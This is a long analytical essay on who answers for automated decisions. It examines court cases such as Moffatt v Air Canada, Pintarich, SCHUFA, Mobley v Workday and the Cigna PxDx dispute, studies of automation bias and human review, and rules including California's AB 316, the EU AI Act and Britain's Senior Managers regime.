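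Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The well-known claim that the chatbot was responsible for itself is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase. The airline's own argument was not much better, because companies are generally liable when a human agent carelessly misinforms a customer, so calling the chatbot an agent should have helped Moffatt.

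The tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. According to Pinsent Masons, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate and negligent, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. As for the link, Mondaq's *It was my chatbot, not me* explains that the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which about C$650 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

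A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. A customer who relied on an obviously absurd offer might fail the test of reasonable reliance, and a prominent warning beside the chatbot might change the result. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never learned why the answer was wrong.

### California removes one defense

California has written a similar answer into law. Since 1 January 2026, under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate.

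The law bars defendants from making one argument but leaves the rest of the case unchanged. Under California's general rule, as described by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff still has to prove that lack of care. Defendants keep every other defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also present evidence of other parties' fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

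Suppose one of the invented lender's 1,100 rejected applicants could sue it in California for carelessness. The lender couldn't defend itself by saying that the software had refused the application on its own. It could still argue that the applicant would have failed on other grounds, that nobody could have expected a blank box to count as zero, or that the vendor was mostly to blame. The vendor's manual documented the rule about blanks, which would badly weaken the second argument. Blaming the vendor would bring back the problem of many hands, but in a more useful form, because the lender would have to name whom it blamed and produce evidence.

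Foreseeability could be the larger loophole. The manufacturer of Matthias's learning elevator couldn't plead that the elevator had acted autonomously, but it could make nearly the same argument by pleading that nobody could have foreseen what the elevator would learn. A judge could close this loophole by asking only whether the manufacturer should have expected harmful errors of this general kind. A company that sells a machine that learns by trial and error would find it hard to deny that it should have expected them.

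The statute also defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Robodebt's averaging was ordinary division, so it might fall outside this definition. That probably matters little, because few defendants would argue to a jury that a simple calculation acted autonomously.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't defend against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an automated tool. The rule covers any tool whose score or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so it can apply even when a manager made the final choice. The state's human rights commission can choose to give an employer credit for testing the tool for bias.

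### Why a signature defeats the excuse

Lawyers have blamed the system more often than anyone, because language models invent court cases and lawyers have cited them in their filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The brief cited six cases that did not exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the citations. Schwartz said he hadn't realized that ChatGPT could make cases up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm US$5,000 because the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's output and had stood by the cases after the other side couldn't find them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

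Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires at least one lawyer to sign each filing in their own name. By presenting the filing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Saying that the model supplied the cases and nobody looked them up therefore fails as an excuse, because the lawyer is admitting that there was no reasonable inquiry.

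This principle is much older than language models. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility "personal, nondelegable" and held that a judge could punish only the individual who signed, not the law firm. A 1993 amendment normally makes the firm responsible as well.

Fines have not stopped people from submitting AI-fabricated material to courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about such material, which held more than 500 decisions from many countries by the end of 2025. Some involve people who represented themselves, and the count omits false citations that nobody noticed. Judges typically respond with a warning or a fine of a few thousand dollars, and sometimes make the lawyer pay the other side's costs. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer US$10,000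 for a brief that contained 21 fabricated case quotations out of 23.

Judge Anna Manasco of Alabama decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that fines were too weak. One lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and two others had let the motions be filed under their names without checking them. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar, but did not sanction their firm.

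The lender's reviewer also left a name beside each refusal. But clicking "confirm" did not certify that the reviewer had made an inquiry, and the reviewer could not have made one in a minute with only a score. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation and has every reason to do so, whereas nobody at the lender stood to gain by checking the reviewer's work.

### A letter that was not a decision

In the Australian case, by contrast, the government won by showing that an official had not thought about a letter. Pintarich, a taxpayer, owed a large tax bill with interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including estimated interest, by the end of January. He paid on time, but the office later told him that he still owed interest.

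In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court accepted that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest on a tax debt, and so was not bound by a letter saying it had. An officer had typed information into a program that generated the letter from a template, and had not read the result before it went out. He gave evidence that he had never meant to cancel the interest. The judges applied a test from earlier cases, which requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed.

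Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He thought that letting an official disown something that looked exactly like a decision, because it didn't match what the official had been thinking, would undermine basic principles of administrative law. A taxpayer who receives a letter can't check what the sender was thinking. The majority replied that the circumstances were unusual, and the High Court declined to hear an appeal.

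The majority had a fair point about this letter, since a template error could otherwise cancel a large debt that nobody had considered canceling. But their test is much harder to apply to a system that runs without human thought. Huggins (2021) observes that Australian courts require a human mental process for a valid decision, while many automated decisions involve little or no human input. The main federal statute for challenging government action in court covers "decisions", so an agency might argue that an automated output isn't a decision and can't be challenged under the statute. The test could also hurt an agency, because someone who receives an automated debt notice could argue that nobody ever decided they owed the money.

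The legal scholar David Tan has proposed a "manifestation principle" that judges such cases partly from the outside. Under this principle, summarized by barnoldlaw (2023), an output can count as a decision if the outside world would understand the agency's conduct as the product of a thinking person. Pintarich's letter would probably meet this test.

Parliament can also settle the matter by statute. Australia's social security law treats the output of an approved computer program as a decision of the department's secretary. People can therefore challenge the output, but the secretary is formally the author of decisions that no human has seen.

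### Australia's unfinished framework

The Australian Government accepted the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework on automated decisions and a body to monitor them. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a public consultation drew over 40 submissions. In July 2026, ministers listed a framework "to better regulate" automated decisions among their plans in the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, but gave no draft or date.

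Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess a system's risks before using it, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let a human override high-risk decisions. The bill would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them. An independent's bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support.

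In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Chaney (2026) identifies a gap in the government's AI policy, which requires agencies to designate an accountable official for each use of AI but doesn't cover other automation. The policy wouldn't have covered Robodebt, and on Chaney's reading it doesn't cover the aged-care algorithm. A department may therefore have to name an official accountable for a chatbot that summarizes meetings but not for the formula that sets an 85-year-old's care budget.

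Meanwhile, the government's 2026 bill on disability support would expressly allow computers to make decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgment, such as whether a person gets funding, according to UTS (2026). Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*, reports that the bill also covers decisions in which somebody would otherwise have to form a state of mind. That wording would get around the problem in *Pintarich* by letting a program replace the missing mental process. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the purpose more narrowly, as automating administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. The government promises safeguards, including an amendment requiring the agency's head to publish details of certain automated arrangements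 at least seven days before they start, but a week's notice would have done little to help anyone find the flaw in Robodebt.

Private companies face a smaller change. From 10 December 2026, Australian organizations covered by the privacy law must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty may apply even when a person makes the final decision.

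### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's Court of Justice addressed the same question by asking how much effect an output had, whereas the Australian majority had asked what an official was thinking.

The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said that it only gave information to lenders, who made the decisions. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. SCHUFA could say that it had only produced a score, and the lender could say that a human had been involved in its decision and that it couldn't have explained the score anyway.

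In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in the law's protection, because the duties would fall on the lender, which wouldn't understand the score, rather than on the company that produced it.

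This makes it risky for the invented lender to have a reviewer sign off on the software's output and call the result a human decision. If it operated in the EU and its reviewers confirmed every refusal, a regulator could treat the vendor's score as the decision. The vendor would then need one of the permitted grounds, such as necessity for a contract, specific legislation or the applicant's explicit consent. Applicants would usually gain the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

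The court didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly". A lender whose reviewers follow the score 99% of the time probably meets the test, but it's unclear whether one at 70% does. High agreement can also mean that reviewers looked carefully and found the scores sound. In Britain, which has loosened its own restrictions on automated decisions, the data protection regulator's draft guidance focuses on the reviewer instead. As Stevens & Bolton explain, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it.

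A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with secrecy. A phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that considers some of this a trade secret must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side. The ruling weakens the barrier Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, at least for people willing to go to court.

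### Can the vendor be liable too?

An American court is considering whether a company that sells hiring software can share the employer's liability. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him. Mobley says more than 100 employers using Workday's tools rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

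In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Lin distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote, as a spreadsheet might. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The ruling doesn't establish that Workday's software rejected anyone, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

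On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, that each customer chooses whether to switch those features on, and that recruiters make the final choice. On this view, a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent.

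The company also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since almost every job applicant gets rejections and silence. The relevant question is whether older applicants got them more often where the features were on, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include age.

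Workday's argument has some merit where a recruiter read every application. But if vendors could blame recruiters while recruiters blamed the score, applicants could be left with no one to hold responsible. The agency theory would make the vendor liable as well as the employer. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. In June 2026, the company also failed to get the claims under California law dismissed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

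### Who inside the organization has to answer?

Most of these rules decide which organization pays or owes an explanation. They say much less about who inside it must answer.

| Case or rule | Who is liable or bound | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The airline | Nobody explained how the chatbot worked |
| AB 316 | A defendant found liable on ordinary grounds | Whoever the plaintiff's lawyers manage to question |
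| False citations | The lawyer who signed, and normally the firm | The signer, to the judge |
| *Pintarich* | Nobody | The officer, whose evidence helped the tax office win |
| SCHUFA | The company that produces the score | The company, to the applicant |
| *Mobley* | Undecided | Undecided |

An employer usually pays for harm its employees cause at work, so the employees may never have to explain what they did. If the lender compensated all 1,100 applicants, the manager who set the one-minute pace could keep the same job and salary, and perhaps receive a bonus for the year's fast approvals.

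A lawsuit can bring out a personal account, because lawyers can question witnesses under oath and demand internal messages, including the manager's messages from the month of the purchase. But the lender can avoid this by settling early, and it has the strongest reason to settle when the messages are embarrassing. A large enough payment might lead the board to investigate privately, but C$812 would be too small.

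Criminal law may eventually reach further. Australia's government plans safety rules for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) quotes a lawyer, Avinash Singh, describing a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for "a company or individual". If prosecutors could charge either, the company would probably be easier to convict, because they wouldn't have to identify which employee should have prevented the harm.

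## Does a human reviewer restore accountability?

Lawmakers often respond to automated decisions by requiring a person to approve each one. In theory, this person catches the software's mistakes and answers for the decision afterward. The hypothetical lender had such a reviewer and still refused 1,100 qualified applicants. Critics consider this kind of failure normal and mostly blame the review requirement itself.

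### The case against the human check

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that officials may disagree with the software. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that reviewers can override the output, understand how the system works, and consider other evidence.

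Green argues that people can't do what policies requiring human review expect of them. If a law restricts only fully automated decisions, an organization can avoid it by having someone approve each decision as a formality. Giving reviewers real discretion helps less than one might hope, because in many studies people rejected good advice from software and accepted bad advice. London police officers who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of the software's recommendations don't reliably help either, since in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. It is also odd to ask staff to check the predictions of software that their agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

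Green also argues that human oversight lets agencies shift blame. An agency can praise the software for its accuracy and then, when someone objects, point out that a person makes the final decision. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it to critics as only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use the system. A policy of human oversight can therefore create a moral crumple zone in advance, by putting a person in place to take the blame for the system's errors.

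Courts can make a similar mistake. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one sentence because the judge said it would have been the same without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those cases need a better safeguard than the judge's assurance that the score didn't matter.

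Green doesn't conclude that software should decide alone. Agencies would have to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it, and the public would have to approve. Even if most of this is right, a reviewer may not always draw blame away from those in charge. The effect depends on whether the forum stops asking questions once it has identified the reviewer, and reviewers can also be useful witnesses. Both points matter in a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna.

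### A hundred hours of review

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna handled this for certain tests and treatments, using a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). According to internal documents and former employees, it worked like this:

1. Cigna drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one.
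2. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the list.
3. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.
4. The patient received a letter with the doctor's signature.

The documents showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. The table shows how much work different review times would require, assuming a full-time doctor works about 350 hours in two months.

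| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than a third of one |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | About 14 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | About 71 |

One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed of about 1.2 seconds per claim, that takes about 40 hours. At five minutes per claim, it would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

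Speed seems to have been the system's purpose. In an ordinary refusal, a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, which could cost a few hundred dollars. The tests on the list typically cost about that much, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Careful review could easily have cost more than that. The medical directors also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they were clearing PxDx cases.

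Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

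Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, the company disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

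Cigna is right that checking whether a diagnosis is on a list doesn't take long, but a clerk could do that too. If the doctors did nothing more, their signatures implied a medical judgment that nobody had made.

Six patients sued Cigna. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that a doctor's sign-off was enough. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan with this wording doesn't let an algorithm decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". He added that at 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

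As in the early Workday ruling, the judge took the allegations as true, so the decision doesn't establish how long the doctors spent. The patients lost much of their case. Three could not pursue their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used the system on them, and they had no evidence that it had. All six lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed that August, the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

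In this case, blame extended beyond the reviewers to the company. ProPublica named three of the doctors, but the patients sued Cigna. Former Cigna doctors also helped expose the practice. "We literally click and submit," one said. If the software had sent the letters by itself, fewer people could have described how little review took place.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time might defer to the software. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. A person may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or may miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and healthcare.

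*Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) tested whether the first kind of error occurs in public administration. Participants in the Netherlands imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

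| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people relied on the written evaluation, and who had produced the score made no significant difference in either group of citizens. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and no longer significant (6.9% against 8.8%). This suggests the scandal had made civil servants more wary, although nobody had surveyed them before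 it.

Some participants may have followed the score when it fitted a stereotype. In the second group of citizens, 12.3% followed a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% if the surname was Dutch. The difference was only borderline significant and did not clearly depend on whether the score came from a machine. Among the civil servants, the pattern reversed, with 5.0% following the score for the Moroccan surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one. They may have learned from the scandal, or they may have answered carefully because the survey came from a panel linked to the government.

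These results are encouraging, but they come from people who had contrary evidence in front of them. The lender's reviewer saw only a score, and Cigna's doctors reportedly never opened the file, so neither had a written evaluation on the screen to weigh against the system's output. The participants also made only one decision each. A reviewer who has found no errors in the last 500 cases has little reason to examine the next one closely, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as people gain experience with systems that usually work.

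### When disagreeing takes more work

The design of a form can also push reviewers toward agreement. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers in Virginia interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score, and pass on a recommendation to release or detain. An officer who disagrees with the software's recommendation has to write a short justification. Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. One officer who overrode recommendations freely said the state had questioned him about it but never punished him.

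Requiring reasons for disagreement is sensible, since it gives the judge something to question and discourages officers from acting on a whim, but officers can agree without giving any. Kentucky's judges, whom Albright studied, also had to give a reason only when they disagreed, though two words were enough. Such a rule would discourage disagreement more at the lender, where reviewers had about a minute per case. If an override took five minutes to write up, each one would put the reviewer four cases behind.

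Officers in Virginia found ways around the rules. When a defendant was close to the cut-off, one officer would change the answers about employment and drug abuse "to see where it falls", and sometimes kept the change. Others sent the judge notes about aggravating or mitigating circumstances without recording an override. The official override rate doesn't include these cases, and Riley doesn't estimate how common they are.

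Fear of blame influenced some overrides. One officer always recommended against bail for people charged with rape, whatever the software recommended, in case a released defendant attacked someone else: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". The officer wanted any risky release to be the judge's responsibility.

Another agency instead used the software to protect its officers. They felt that prosecutors blamed them personally for release recommendations, so the agency began printing a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation was auto-generated and didn't reflect the opinion of anyone at the agency. This may have been fair to officers who hadn't chosen the tool, but it also meant that the judge received a recommendation that the agency's staff would not defend.

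### What an override rate can't show

People often judge human review by the rate at which reviewers disagree with the machine. According to Green, some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees too often. A low disagreement rate is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without examining it in a way that could have changed the result.

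Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applications and 20 of the refusals are wrong. Three imaginary reviewers check them:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reads every file and judges it perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 100 cases at random | 100 | 2 | 98 | 116 |

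The perfect reviewer agrees with the software 98% of the time, which an outsider could mistake for rubber-stamping. The random reviewer appears far more independent but leaves almost six times as many wrong decisions as the reviewer who reads nothing. To tell them apart, someone has to know which refusals were wrong. If nobody knows that, it helps to know how long the reviewers took and what they could see.

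### Most judges override badly

Real reviewers can resemble one who overrides at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's recommendations and frequently overrode them. The researchers asked whether each judge's overrides led to more or less pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) than following the algorithm would have.

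A strict judge will see less misconduct because they release fewer people, so a comparison between the judge and the algorithm has to hold the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm would have released a slightly different 80, of whom only 10 would have committed misconduct, the judge's overrides made the outcome worse.

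Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore use the results of lenient judges, who released more people, to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The findings held up under several versions of this estimate.

On average, overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

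The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court couldn't have found its best judges by counting overrides. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

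An agency that wants better decisions therefore shouldn't simply encourage reviewers to override the algorithm more often. The study doesn't show that the agency should forbid overrides either, since a ban would also stop the best judges from improving on the algorithm. The study does suggest that a reviewer needs relevant information the software lacks. The lender's reviewer could have corrected the refusals by learning that an applicant was self-employed, but without that fact, any overrides would have been guesses.

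### When review helps

Evidence from child protection is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide which ones to investigate, with help from a risk score. The staff overrode many of the scores that were wrong. Green acknowledges this as an exception to the general pattern.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial (N = 4,681) that gave some child protection workers access to an algorithm when deciding which cases to investigate. Access reduced hospitalizations related to maltreatment, especially among disadvantaged groups, and the agency's surveillance of Black children. Workers shifted investigations toward children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm.

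In this trial, adding an algorithm improved human decisions. The trial did not test whether adding a human improves an algorithm's decisions, because it had no group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. That estimate is less certain than the experimental result, but it is evidence against the idea that human judgment only adds noise.

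The trial also comes close to Green's proposal that agencies test whether people and software work well together before relying on them. But the better outcomes don't show whether anyone became more accountable, because how well a worker can explain a decision may not match how good the decision was.

### What Europe will require

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most of the policies Green examined, because it regulates what the reviewer must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to:

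- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

The lender would find it hard to reconcile these duties with a one-minute review of a bare score. But neither article sets a minimum review time or the share of mistakes a reviewer should catch. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people received training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

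These duties don't apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, a European version of the lender would mainly be subject to data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling.

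## Which arrangements keep a named person accountable?

Europe's new duties concern the person who checks an output. But at the invented lender, much of the harm came from the manager's earlier choices to buy the tool, set the cut-off and allow a minute per case. The reviewer couldn't have answered for those choices. Laws such as California's AB 316 stop a company from blaming its software, but they don't determine which employee has to explain. Some governments, and the developers of one very large piece of software, have therefore tried naming someone in advance to answer for a system or a piece of work.

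Writing down a name is easy. The lender had a reviewer's name beside every refusal and was hardly more accountable for it.

### What the person needs

Bovens's definition of accountability already supplies the forum and the possible consequences. The rest comes from asking what someone would need in order to give a useful explanation, and when it would be unfair to demand one. That makes seven conditions:

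| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Designated in advance | The organization picks a culprit afterward, and may well pick someone junior |
| Able to stop or change the system | The person takes the blame for a result they could only watch |
| Informed | The person can truthfully plead ignorance, like the lender's executive, who saw nothing but passes |
| Given time | The signature proves only that somebody clicked |
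| Recorded | People can dispute later who knew what and who agreed to it |
| Answerable to an independent forum | The person explains things to a boss who may also want the matter to go away |
| Exposed to consequences | A poor explanation costs no more than a good one |

It is fair to question the named person if they had power, information and time. Without these, they become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they could do little to control. Questioning them is useful if there is a record to examine, a forum to hold the questioning and consequences that can follow. A manager who controls a system without these is in charge of it but not accountable for it. Naming the person in advance makes the questioning both fairer and more useful. Someone who learns in March that they will have to answer for a system in December can still ask for the test results or turn the job down.

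Robodebt suggests two refinements. The Ombudsman was independent but relied on documents that officials had selected, so a forum also needs its own way to get the records. Officials also need to face consequences after they leave the job, because the Australian Public Service Commission could not sanction those who had already left.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime comes closest to meeting all seven. It began in 2016, after a financial crisis that had left little confidence in the oversight of banks, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, deals with the soundness of banks and insurers. For a senior manager,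 the regime works roughly like this:

1. The regulators list the senior roles, such as chief executive or head of operations.
2. The firm writes down what each senior manager is responsible for, and a regulator approves the person before they start.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
4. The regulator can fine or ban that person if it shows that they failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have been expected to take.

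The fourth step keeps the regime from punishing people for bad luck. A manager who took reasonable steps is not liable for the firm's breach, even if those steps failed to prevent it. An earlier plan would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect.

A 2018 case closely resembles machine sign-off, although it involved no AI. The bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many then had trouble using their accounts. Before the move, the company that built and ran the platform had sent TSB a letter confirming that it was ready. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It held him responsible despite the letter, because he hadn't made sure the bank properly checked the supplier's readiness, including the supplier's dependence on other companies.

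### What are reasonable steps when software acts?

The regulators think the regime already covers AI, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*. In 2023 the industry largely agreed, and respondents to the Bank of England's *FS2/23* thought firms' existing governance was sufficient for the risks. By January 2026 the industry sounded less comfortable. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* describes complaints that nobody knew what the regime required of senior managers on AI. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance these managers must have when AI harms a customer.

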